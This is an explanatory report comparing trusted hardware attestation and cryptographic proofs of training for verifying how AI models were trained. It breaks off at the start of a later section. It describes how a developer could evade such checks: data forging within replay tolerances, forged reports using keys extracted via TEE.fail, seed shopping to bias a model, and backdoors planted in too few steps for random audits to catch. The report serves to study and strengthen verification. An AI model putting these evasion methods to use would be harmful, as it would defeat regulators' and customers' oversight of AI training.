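# Trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs for training claims: how the threat model decides

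## Training claims, the two tools, and the adversaries

A training claim is a statement about how a developer produced an AI model, such as the data, the training procedure or the amount of computation used. Regulators, customers, courts and rival governments may want more than the developer's word. Researchers call the party making the claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier, terms borrowed from cryptography.

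Two tools can back a training claim. Trusted hardware is a processor that isolates a computation from its operator and signs a report of what it ran. A cryptographic proof of training is a mathematical object that accompanies the model and that nobody can feasibly produce unless the stated computation leads to that model. Either tool lets the verifier trust something narrower than the developer, such as a chip maker, a sealed server or the hardness of a mathematical problem. Whether that is an improvement depends on the threat model, which specifies who may cheat, what they control and what they want.

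Most training claims today rely on neither trusted hardware nor cryptographic proofs. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that all of them depend on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

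### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that model M came from dataset D by procedure P, with under $10^{25}$ operations. That sounds like one claim. It contains at least five:

1. The developer trained M on all of D. A developer who promised to include safety data might quietly skip it.
2. Nothing from outside D went in. Copyright holders and weapons inspectors care about this one.
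3. The training followed P, including its settings and its starting weights (the numbers that make up the model before training begins).
4. The total computation stayed under $10^{25}$ operations.
5. Nobody trained M any further afterwards.

One of these can be true while another is false. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new data, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to figures that Ansari cites. So a developer could follow P exactly and later fine-tune M on undeclared data, and its claim about the $10^{25}$ could still be true.

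The starting weights deserve more attention than they usually get. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the claim to verify as that the delivered model is the result of training from starting weights with a known and trusted fingerprint, using a given dataset, settings and number of steps. Without the trusted fingerprint, a developer could start from a model with extensive earlier training that they want to hide, and truthfully describe only the last stage.

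The regulator could instead try to examine M itself using membership inference, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such a guess is statistically unsound as proof. Measuring the test's false-alarm rate would require running it on comparable models that never saw the record, and nobody can afford to retrain a large model for that. The researchers accept three kinds of evidence from a finished model: specially planted test records, watermarked data and training text that the model can reproduce. These show only that data was used, so showing that data was left out requires evidence about the training process.

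### Checkpoints, commitments and replay

Training is a long series of small corrections. At each step the program takes a small batch of examples $B_i$, works out in which direction the weights $\theta_i$ should move to reduce the model's error on that batch, and moves them a little:

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta \nabla L(B_i; \theta_i)$$

Here $L$ measures the error, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The checkpoints and the batches between them form a record of the run, which researchers call an execution trace or a training transcript.

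Developers will not publish that record, but they can fix its contents in advance. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same string. Publishing the string is a commitment. According to Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a commitment must reveal nothing about the contents (hiding), and its maker must not be able to open it later to different contents (binding). An outsider who guesses the contents can confirm the guess by hashing it, so careful schemes mix in a random value before hashing. To commit to thousands of checkpoints at once, the prover can hash each one, then hash the hashes in pairs until one remains. That last hash is the root of a Merkle tree, and the prover can later open one checkpoint without showing the rest. In *SciCheck*,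 a scheme that lets one scientist check another's training run, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) have the prover post one such root per epoch (one pass through the data).

With commitments in place, the verifier can replay part of the run by loading a committed checkpoint, redoing the next few steps on the committed batches, and checking whether they produce the next checkpoint. Replaying the whole run would take as much compute as the original training.

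The results never match perfectly, because adding floating-point numbers in a different order gives slightly different sums, and software picks the order on the fly to suit the hardware. The verifier therefore has to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest developer can try to exploit. In a data forging attack, the developer replaces a batch that held, say, pirated books with an innocent batch that would have moved the weights almost identically, then attributes the small mismatch to the hardware. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the errors from existing forgeries and from honest reruns. The forgeries' errors were far larger, often by several orders of magnitude, so a verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of real noise will catch them. This result covers only known attacks. The researchers conjecture that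 exact forgery is computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it.

Tight tolerances are also not always available. On one small image classifier, Nguyen and colleagues got tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 means the committed result is off by the entire distance the weights moved. A tolerance of 0.84 can let large deviations go undetected.

A cruder trick is to write a transcript that is consistent but false. In the simplest version, the prover claims that the "random" starting weights happened to equal M. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) blocks this by deriving the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset. Changing one bit of D then changes the whole run, so the prover cannot work backwards from the desired final weights. The verifier must also confirm that the transcript's segments connect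 to each other and to the submitted model. As described, SciCheck would let a scientist commit to one run and submit the model from another, a gap that Nguyen and colleagues point out themselves. Closing it takes little compute, because the verifier only has to check that each segment's final hash equals the next segment's first, and that the last hash matches the submitted model.

### The two tools

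A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. It can issue an attestation, a signed report of the hardware and software it is running, and the verifier checks the signature against a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the training program runs inside the TEE and hashes whatever it reads and writes, the signed report can link D, P and M without revealing them, and the verifier does not have to repeat the training. The guarantee depends on the root of trust, which every later check assumes is sound. Here the root of trust is the manufacturer's key and the chip that protects it, and anyone who extracts a valid signing key can sign false reports.

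A proof of training needs no special chip. The prover commits to D and M and computes a proof that procedure P, applied to the committed data, yields the committed model. The proof should be sound, meaning that a false statement passes only with negligible probability. If it is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the data or the weights beyond the truth of the statement. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it. Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, estimate that proving every training step of VGG-11, an image classifier from 2014, would take 118,671 hours, or more than thirteen years.

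Replay combines well with trusted hardware. In AFTUNE, a system built by Jin and colleagues, a cloud provider trains on ordinary accelerators at close to full speed and sends the client hashes during training. Later the client picks blocks of the computation at random, and a TEE on the provider's premises replays them and reports only whether the results match the hashes, so the client never sees the weights.

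### Mislabelled data and other runs

Imagine that the regulator gets everything: flawless attestation, flawless proof, every step covered. The claim about M can still mislead in two ways.

The first problem is that data can be mislabelled. A commitment fixes which bytes the developer used, but it does not show that a file named "licensed news archive" holds licensed news. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that someone has authenticated the committed dataset, which they describe as a standard assumption in the literature on proofs of training. Their threat model excludes a provider who can freely choose or forge the dataset. Attested hardware has the same limit, since it hashes a mislabelled file just as it hashes a correctly labelled one. Balan and colleagues divide the life of a model into six stages, from collecting raw data to removing data after training, and a proof of training covers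 one of them.

The other problem is that even a perfect proof about M doesn't show whether the developer trained a second model on forbidden data in the same building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states might check one another, therefore splits verification in two. The verifier must confirm that declared uses of computing power are accurately described and within the rules, and separately that there were no undeclared uses. A sensible cheater would target the weaker check. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, had earlier proposed ruling out forbidden training runs by accounting for what the chips were doing instead.

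Both gaps can occur with a single model. A developer could train a large "teacher" above the $10^{25}$ threshold, never release it, and use its outputs to train M, a loophole that Ansari describes. D would then consist partly of the teacher's text. Every statement in the proof about M would be true, but the regulator would have missed the teacher's training run.

### Five questions about the setting

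The same proof or attestation can be strong evidence in one setting and nearly worthless in another, depending mostly on the answers to five questions.

1. Who has physical access to the machines? Shavit reports the general view among hardware security specialists that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. Most such attacks damage the chip, though, and an inspector who gets to look may find the traces. Custody matters enormously for hardware evidence and hardly at all for the soundness of a proof.

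2. Who made the chips? An attestation is only as good as the manufacturer behind the key. If the verifier suspects that the manufacturer and the prover are working together, the signature settles little. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification built into chips.

3. What must stay secret, and from whom? Tan and colleagues speak of auditing when the verifier may see the training data and of certification when it may not. Choi and colleagues assumed a verifier who receives data, weights and code and keeps them safe. With such a verifier, plain replay goes a long way and the zero-knowledge property buys little.

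4. Who is the verifier? It might be a colleague, a customer, a regulator, the general public or a hostile government. Replay convinces whoever ran it and whoever trusts that person, and it takes suitable hardware. Many kinds of proof will convince any number of strangers.

5. How long must the evidence hold? A TEE has some of its cryptography built into the silicon. If that cryptography breaks, the owner has to replace the hardware, a limitation that Ansari takes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. A treaty may need records that outlive several generations of chips.

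### Three tiers of adversary

Whether hardware is tamper-proof depends on who is tampering with it. Ansari sorts the possible attackers of governance hardware into three tiers and sets a different standard of defence for each.

| Adversary | Realistic attacks | Standard of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial actors avoiding costs or reporting duties | Mostly logical: altered firmware where start-up checks are weak, workloads disguised to fool classifiers, flaws in licence checks | Make cheating cost more than compliance, using signed firmware, secure boot and hardware roots of trust |
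| Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions | Selective physical attacks: reading secrets from power use or electromagnetic emissions, voltage glitches that corrupt a check | Make cheating cost more than compliance, which now also takes protection against physical attack |
| States with semiconductor laboratories | Opening chips, probing and editing their circuits, planting a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging | Make tampering leave evidence that inspection, chip analysis or registry records can reveal |

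When the adversary is a state, then, the standard is tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware. This follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors cannot stop a government from diverting nuclear material but may detect it. Ansari thinks this standard may be enough because editing chips one at a time does not scale to thousands of them. A backdoor planted at the factory can reach that many chips, and Ansari treats it as the more serious threat from a state.

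The bottom tier seems a little too optimistic, because a company that runs its own data centre has the chips on site all year, and only budget and motive keep it from attacking them physically. Ansari cites a RAND report finding that the security features of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, do not protect its operation from physical attack at all. The tiers also fit hardware much better than proofs. Being able to dissect chips does not help an adversary break a proof's soundness, and a start-up can mislabel a dataset as easily as a superpower can.

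### How many steps to check

Shavit assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that wants to break the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The verifier therefore needs only a good enough chance of catching it, and for replay that chance is easy to calculate.

Say a fraction $d$ of the steps in the transcript is false, and the verifier replays $k$ steps chosen at random. One choice lands on an honest step with probability $1-d$. All $k$ choices do so with probability $(1-d)^k$, and in that case the cheat escapes. So

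$$P(\text{caught}) = 1-(1-d)^k$$

With $d$ = 1% and $k$ = 300, the verifier catches the cheat with probability $1 - 0.99^{300}$, about 95%. This formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so 300 checks work as well for a million steps as for ten thousand. The probability is slightly higher if the verifier never picks the same step twice. Before this reasoning was applied to AI, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues used it in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* to check whether a storage company still holds a customer's file. If the company has corrupted 1% of 10,000 blocks, asking about 460 of them reveals the corruption with more than 99% probability.

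Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on real training runs, with models of at most 500,000 parameters. They fabricated 10%, 30% or 50% of a run and replayed ten segments. The formula predicts that at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% of the fakes, respectively, should get through. The measured rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and zero. Nearly all the excess over the predictions was due to chance in which segments were drawn, but one fake passed because the loose tolerance accepted a partly fabricated segment that the verifier had drawn. The formula assumes that a replayed false step always fails. If it fails only half the time, $d$ is in effect halved, and the 95% above drops to about 78%.

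The verifier must also keep the draws secret until the prover has committed to the whole run. If the verifier announces them epoch by epoch, a prover who has seen all $k$ knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

The main weakness of random checks is that they are unlikely to catch cheating when $d$ is small. If one step in a million is false, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it, and one or a handful of false steps may be enough to plant a backdoor. Replaying the later steps does not help, because each replay starts from a checkpoint that already carries the damage. Choi and colleagues concede that, for this reason, their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or copyright violations. For stored files, Ateniese and colleagues addressed the problem by adding enough redundancy that the owner can repair any damage too small to detect, but a training run has no spare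 copy of the honest result to repair from.

A verifier who knows which phases of training are most worth attacking can do somewhat better by checking those more often. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the general formula. If step $t$ has its own probability $p_t$ of a check, the chance of catching a set $F$ of false steps is

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1-\prod_{t \in F}(1-p_t)$$

A verifier can check the dangerous phases more often without raising the expected total number of checks. But the other phases then get fewer checks, and an attacker who can guess the schedule will target those phases. Closing the gap entirely requires covering every step, either by proving the whole run or by training inside attested hardware from start to finish.

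## What an attestation from a confidential GPU server proves, and to whom

Chip makers built attestation mainly for cloud customers. A hospital that rents a server wants to know, before it uploads patient records, that the machine is running the hospital's own program and that the cloud company can't look inside. A training claim is about what happened in the past rather than what is running now, and it covers data and weights as well as software, so the developer has to build something on top of the attestation. The hospital is also usually content to trust the company that guards the building, but a regulator may not be, because that company may be the developer.

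### From the factory to the verifier

One example is a server with an AMD processor and eight NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. AMD's TEE, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the physical one. Intel's counterpart, TDX, works in much the same way. The operator manages virtual machines with a program called a hypervisor, which can start and stop the protected machine but can't read its memory.

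The chain begins at the factory, where AMD burns secret values into each processor. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, handles these secrets (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). It starts before the main cores, and the operator's software cannot read its internal state.

The Secure Processor first runs code that nobody can change after manufacture. That code checks AMD's firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) before starting it, a procedure known as secure boot. The chip then derives its signing key from both the factory secret and the firmware version, so that a chip with old, flawed firmware cannot sign as if it were up to date. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, set out the derivation. In simplified form, with a root secret $s$, a hash function $H$ and a version number $v$ from 0 to 255, the firmware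 receives

$$k_v = H^{255-v}(s)$$

which is the result of hashing $s$ over and over, $255-v$ times. Newer firmware can compute the older keys by hashing further. Older firmware would have to run the hash backwards to get a newer key, and nobody knows how to do that.

Next comes the customer's software. As the virtual machine's first contents go into memory, page by page, the Secure Processor updates a running hash called the launch measurement:

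$$m_i = \text{SHA-384}(m_{i-1},\ \text{SHA-384}(\text{page}_i),\ \text{address}_i,\ \text{type}_i,\ \text{permissions}_i)$$

Changing one byte of a page, or the order of the pages, changes the final value. In a typical setup, the measurement covers the boot firmware, the operating system kernel, a small starting file system, the start-up settings and the processor's initial state. It leaves out everything the virtual machine loads later, such as files from a disk or code from the network.

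Once running, the virtual machine can request a report of about one kilobyte. The report contains the measurement, the chip's identifier, the firmware versions, settings such as whether debugging is on, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine can set to any value. The Secure Processor signs the report. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key, so a verifier who has AMD's root certificate can check the signature.

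The GPUs need their own reports. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each GPU leaves the factory with a private signing key that no software can read. An NVIDIA service checks the GPU's and CPU's reports against reference values for unmodified systems. NVIDIA also publishes the certificates behind its attestations.

The last step is to compare the measurements with expected values, which takes more preparation than checking the signatures. A measurement is only a hash, so someone must already have built the approved software, inspected it and recorded its hash. Asad and colleagues stress that the measurement identifies the software without showing whether it is any good, and that a program with a backdoor still gets a valid report. A mismatch does not necessarily mean tampering. NVIDIA has warned that a legitimate repair to faulty memory on its Hopper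 GPUs changes the measured values, so checks with older drivers fail.

### From running software to a trained model

So far the verifier has learned that a particular program started on genuine chips. There is nothing yet about the dataset D or the model M. The place to add them is the 64-byte field, which has room for the hash of a longer document. Asad and colleagues describe this pattern for any set of claims, under the name of a manifest. For a training claim it could work like this:

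1. The approved training program is part of the measured software, or a measured loader hashes it before starting it.
2. The program hashes its settings and the starting weights.
3. It hashes the data as it reads them and compares the result with the developer's earlier commitment to D.
4. When training ends, it hashes the final weights.
5. It writes all these hashes into a manifest, puts the manifest's hash into the 64-byte field and requests a signed report.

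The verifier then checks the signatures, the measurement and the manifest's hash, and finally checks whether the last entry in the manifest matches the model the developer delivered.

The hardware will sign any 64 bytes, true or false. The manifest is credible only because the measurement shows which program wrote it, and only if someone has read that program and confirmed that it hashes the same data it trains on. A program that hashes the whole dataset at the start and reads it again from disk during training does not guarantee this, because the operator controls the disk and could swap the files in between.

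Long runs crash, and SEV-SNP does not stop an operator from switching the machine off. Each restart creates a new virtual machine with a new report, so the manifest for each stretch of the run must include the hash of the checkpoint it started from. The verifier must then link the stretches, as with the segments of a replayed transcript.

Done properly, attestation gives the verifier evidence that training followed P and used all of D and nothing else, and of how many operations the program performed. If the delivered model's hash matches, nobody has trained that copy further. Attestation gives no evidence about other machines, or about a fine-tuned copy that the developer keeps elsewhere.

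Few ready-made tools exist for this. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, lists AICert, an open-source tool for verifiable training from the company Mithril Security. According to the guide, AICert was still under development in August 2025 and should not be used in production.

### Many GPUs at once

Large training runs spread one model over thousands of GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. If those exchanges are unprotected, the operator can read or alter the training without compromising any protected chip. Confidential computing now supports multiple GPUs within one server, although older papers often list missing multi-GPU support as an obstacle to attested training.

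On Hopper, NVIDIA offered a mode that protects eight GPUs and four switches as a unit and attests both, but leaves traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted. For the newer B200, NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still covered only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA now supports up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs together, with encrypted NVLink.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on such a server with the protection on and off. With a common 16-bit number format, a training step for a model of 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 seconds without it, a 13% increase. A second model, which activates only part of its network for each input, slowed by 11%. With 8-bit numbers, the 41-billion-parameter model slowed by 24%. The slowdown came entirely from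 encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and the arithmetic ran at full speed. They measured only performance and assumed the protection was secure.

Normally a network card can write straight into a GPU's memory, but the confidential mode blocks this, so data sent between servers must pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect on performance. They expect a new standard for attaching devices securely to make this extra step unnecessary, but in June 2026 the necessary hardware and drivers were not yet available for their system.

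A training run is easier to check when it uses fewer, larger units. At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which VentureBeat reported extends encryption across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing. A run on 10,000 GPUs would still involve 139 such racks, compared with 1,250 eight-GPU servers. Someone has to check the reports from all of them and make sure that they exchange training data only with each other, because a single server with a forged report could otherwise feed false updates into the whole run. Each virtual machine can include the hash of its communication key in its report, so that the others accept messages only from attested machines.

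### Whom the verifier has to trust

The signature is the easy part to check. Behind it stands a fairly long list of people.

| Party | What the verifier takes for granted |
|---|---|
| CPU maker (AMD or Intel) | The chip has no backdoor, the company keeps its root keys safe, and the security firmware has no exploitable flaw |
| GPU maker (NVIDIA) | The same for the GPU, and the reference values are right |
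| Authors of the boot firmware and any cloud software beneath the operating system | Their code starts the approved software and does nothing else |
| Author of the training program | The program hashes the data and weights that it really uses |
| Machine operator | Very little: the hardware should withstand a hostile hypervisor, though the operator can always stop the run |
| Whoever holds the building | Nobody physically attacks the running machine |

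Some of this trust has already proved misplaced. In May 2026 Shen and Qin showed that software alone could extract the root secret $s$ from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Anyone who has $s$ can compute $k_v$ for every version, and so forge a report from that chip with any firmware version. Their result concerns only Milan, and a verifier can refuse reports from that generation.

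Outsiders also have trouble checking NVIDIA's part. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a complex proprietary system with few detailed specifications. A later security review, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, calls the system a major step forward but finds that it protects the bulk of the data better than the information surrounding that data.

The operator row is too optimistic for some clouds, because the operator often writes the firmware too. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, which builds a blockchain on TEEs, compares the main providers. Google publishes its boot firmware as a signed binary, without the source code. It also leaves some configuration data from the host unmeasured, and researchers have shown that such data can be used to inject code into a protected machine. On Azure,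 Intel's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, which handles the measurements of the customer's operating system.

Asad and colleagues point out that a cloud customer usually distrusts a company as the operator of the hypervisor while trusting the same company as the owner of the premises. This makes some sense for a cloud customer. But when a developer trains in its own data centre, the verifier has to trust the prover not to attack its own machines, which is close to accepting the training claim on the prover's word.

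### Execution, measurement and custody

The essay from Ritual separates three layers that people often conflate. Confidential execution keeps the operator's software out of the computation. Measurement, with the signed report, shows which software and configuration are running. Custody concerns who physically holds the machine and whether they protect it from tampering.

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA supply confidential execution and measurement but not custody, largely because of the limits on what a chip can detect. A processor can hash the software it loads, but the hash doesn't show whether the processor is under armed guard or on a workbench. Once the manufacturer has sold the chip, it doesn't know either. Protecting a running machine against physical attacks also costs much more than protecting it against software attacks, and the vendors leave that job to whoever hosts the hardware.

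Since October 2025, one can no longer argue that a valid attestation covers custody indirectly. For years before that, the argument was that physical attacks needed a specialist laboratory, so few people outside governments would manage one and it hardly mattered where the machine was.

### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked current Intel and AMD servers using physical access and equipment that cost under $1,000, much of it second-hand. An earlier estimate for this kind of attack was around $170,000. According to Ritual's essay, the attack takes about 15 minutes. WireTap, a related attack disclosed a month earlier, worked on servers with an older type of memory.

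The results differed by vendor, and the differences matter for training claims.

- **Intel:** The team extracted attestation keys from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. With such a key they could sign any report they liked. They forged one with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at the highest trust level.
- **AMD:** They extracted a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, even with AMD's newest protection switched on. This was the program's key and not the one with which the chip signs its reports.
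- **NVIDIA:** They did not need an NVIDIA key at all. They presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's check while running workloads with no protection. NVIDIA's scheme relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine as its anchor, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains, so forging the CPU's report undermined the GPU's as well.

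A developer with an extracted Intel key could train on pirated books, on ordinary unprotected machines, and then write a manifest listing the licensed dataset and the hash of the finished model. The developer could also forge a report containing the approved program's measurement. Every comparison would succeed, because the developer chose all the values. A hospital that relied on such a report would lose its secrets, while a regulator would have no reliable evidence of what the model was trained on.

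The AMD result is narrower, and a careful design can limit the damage. If the training program generates a key at the start, has the hardware attest to it once, and then signs its own logs with it for three months, an attacker who extracts that key can falsify the logs. If each manifest instead goes directly into a hardware report, the attacker needs the chip's key.

TEE.fail also makes it less likely that inspectors will find traces of an attack afterwards. It targets the traffic between processor and memory, so an inspector who examines only the chip may find nothing wrong.

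The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. Intel and AMD declined to treat it as a flaw. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel wrote that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. It named three generations of Xeon server processors to which the research applies. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

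Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to Intel's decision to accept weaker memory encryption so that it could protect a terabyte of memory on servers. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors, so these servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they run.

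The vendors had made some changes by mid-2026. AMD's current firmware checks at startup for a different physical attack on memory and includes the result in the attestation. The newest report format also lists which protections are active. Neither change stops TEE.fail. Asad and colleagues argue that the attack confirms that AMD chose the right scope for its protections, since AMD never promised to resist it. That is fair to AMD, but buyers do not always hear about this limit. RAND's guide, for example, still repeats one company's description of hardware enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access".

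### When a guarded data centre is enough

The usual reply to TEE.fail is that nobody can walk into a large data centre and attach equipment to a server. This is a good reply, but a limited one. According to Ritual's essay, Google's sites have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring the equipment in, install it on a live machine and get the data out, and several people would probably notice. A cloud company that attacked its own customers would also risk its enormous business if anyone talked.

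How much an attestation proves depends on who controls physical access to the server. A start-up that rents GPUs from a large cloud company has no such access, and the cloud company gains little by helping it cheat, so the start-up's attestations should be good evidence for a customer or a regulator. They are weaker evidence if the cloud company is also a major investor in the start-up. If the developer owns the data centre, it has both a reason to cheat and physical access to the servers, and the site's guards protect only against outsiders.

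The verifier also has to know that the machine is in the guarded building, which a standard attestation does not show. On Google's cloud, the report from an ordinary confidential virtual machine with Intel's technology carries no Google signature. According to the essay, the same published firmware, run on a suitable server in a basement, would produce a report that looks the same. Azure adds a signature from Microsoft, and Amazon's Nitro system adds one from Amazon. However, Nitro has no encrypted memory, and the customer must trust Amazon outright.

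Several efforts aim to supply the missing custody evidence. Intel has published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. When the essay appeared, Intel's tools for the format had not shipped and AMD had announced no equivalent. An alliance called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that a provider controls particular machines, but this does not scale well because they must check each processor separately. The alliance also plans to use the method from *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on how to show that a confidential virtual machine runs in a known data centre. The method links the processor's attestation to a second security module, so it does not depend on the operator's signature.

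An attacker who extracts a key before the server reaches the data centre can still use it after the server arrives. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of approved processors as a stricter defence. Such a list therefore works best if someone has tracked each chip since it left the factory.

Most of this evidence does not help a regulator when the developer owns the data centre. The developer could truthfully sign an ownership endorsement for every processor in the building, but the regulator would learn only that the developer has physical access to the machines. To rely on attestation there, the regulator would need someone independent to control that access with seals, cameras or inspectors.

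## What a cryptographic proof of training proves, and what it leaves to trust

A cryptographic proof of training does not depend on who guards the machines, but it takes far more computation than an attestation. Researchers have found several ways to reduce that computation, but the resulting proofs either prove less or again require some trust in the machines' physical security.

### The relation

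Let $w_t$ be the weights after $t$ training steps, plus anything else that the procedure carries from step to step, such as running averages of earlier gradients. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment $c_D$ to the dataset and a commitment $c_0$ to the starting weights. Afterwards it publishes a commitment $c_T$ to the final weights. The procedure consists of a function Update, which performs one step, and a rule Batch, which uses a seed $s$ to pick the examples for each step. A proof of training shows that the prover knows a dataset $D$ and weights $w_0, \dots, w_T$ that match the three commitments and satisfy

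$$w_{t+1} = \text{Update}(w_t, B_t), \qquad B_t = \text{Batch}(D, s, t), \qquad t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1$$

The word "knows" is necessary because proving only that a suitable dataset exists would show almost nothing. A hash is far shorter than a dataset, so vast numbers of possible files share any given hash. A good proof system guarantees that anyone who can produce an accepted proof holds files that fit.

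Besides being sound and zero-knowledge, the proof system should be complete, meaning that a developer who trained as stated can produce a proof that the verifier accepts. Formally, the system is zero-knowledge if someone who knew only the public values could have produced a transcript that nobody can feasibly distinguish from the real one.

Soundness means that a prover has almost no chance of proving a false statement with any feasible strategy, even if it owns the building, has opened the chips and has rewritten the firmware. TEE.fail extracted keys that the machine's owner was not supposed to have. Most proof systems have no such key, because the secrets are the dataset and the weights, which the developer already has. Some systems do start from public parameters generated with a secret. Anyone who kept that secret could forge proofs, so the prover must not generate the parameters. The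 verifier still needs a computer it trusts to run the check, but an ordinary laptop is enough.

### How a short proof covers a long computation

Training is mostly matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. The core task is therefore to prove that a very long sum is correct without making the verifier add it up. Many proof systems for machine learning use the sumcheck protocol for this. The prover encodes the terms of the sum in a polynomial $g$ with $n$ variables, working with whole numbers modulo a huge prime $p$, and claims that

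$$\sum_{b_1,\dots,b_n \in \{0,1\}} g(b_1,\dots,b_n) = c$$

1. The prover sums over every variable except the first and sends the result, a polynomial $g_1(X)$ in one variable.
2. The verifier checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=c$. It then picks a random number $v_1$ and asks the prover to show that the sum with $v_1$ in first place equals $g_1(v_1)$.
3. They repeat this for each variable. At the end only the single value $g(v_1,\dots,v_n)$ is left, and the verifier checks it against the prover's commitments.

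If $c$ is wrong, the prover has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree $\mu$ agree at most at $\mu$ points, and the prover can escape detection only if the verifier happens to pick one of those points in some round. The chance of this over all rounds is at most $\mu n/p$. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate in *zkLLMPoT* that this chance is below $2^{-248}$ for the largest sum in their system, which has about eight million terms.

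Designers usually replace the verifier's random numbers with hashes of the prover's own messages, which turns the proof into a file that anyone can check. The proof uses exact arithmetic modulo a prime, but GPUs round after almost every operation. Most systems therefore prove a fixed-point version of the computation, which replaces the GPU's floating-point numbers with scaled whole numbers.

### Proofs of the process

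In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) proved the full relation for a fairly large neural network. Their system, Kaizen, makes a sumcheck-based proof for each training step, including backpropagation, which computes how to change each weight. It merges each proof with the proof of all earlier steps, so a single proof covers the run so far and stays at about 1.5 megabytes however long the run gets. In *SUMMER*, Li and Fan (2025) later applied the same recursive idea to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time.

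Kaizen was tested on VGG-11, with ten million parameters and 16 images per training step. The first version took 22 minutes to prove each step, and Liang and colleagues report 882 seconds, about 15 minutes, for the published version. At that speed, proving 300 steps takes about three days, so Kaizen could cover a short fine-tuning run of a small model. Proving all of VGG-11's training would take years.

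A process proof supports more of a developer's claims than any other kind of proof, but it takes its inputs as given, so it cannot reveal whether the data was mislabelled or how the committed initial weights $w_0$ were produced.

The random seed is also an input to training. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, point out that a developer can train many models with different seeds, keep the one with the bias it wants, and give a valid proof for that one. They trained 1,000 models on the same data and compared them with a reference model. A dishonest developer who could choose among them could reverse up to 13.4% of the confident predictions, though they counted any prediction above 55% as confident.

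A single verifier can prevent seed shopping by choosing the seed. Many verifiers can't each choose one, because the developer can't retrain the model for each of them. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from a hash of the dataset, which makes seed shopping harder but doesn't prevent it, because the developer can get a new seed by changing one unimportant record.

### Proofs about the result

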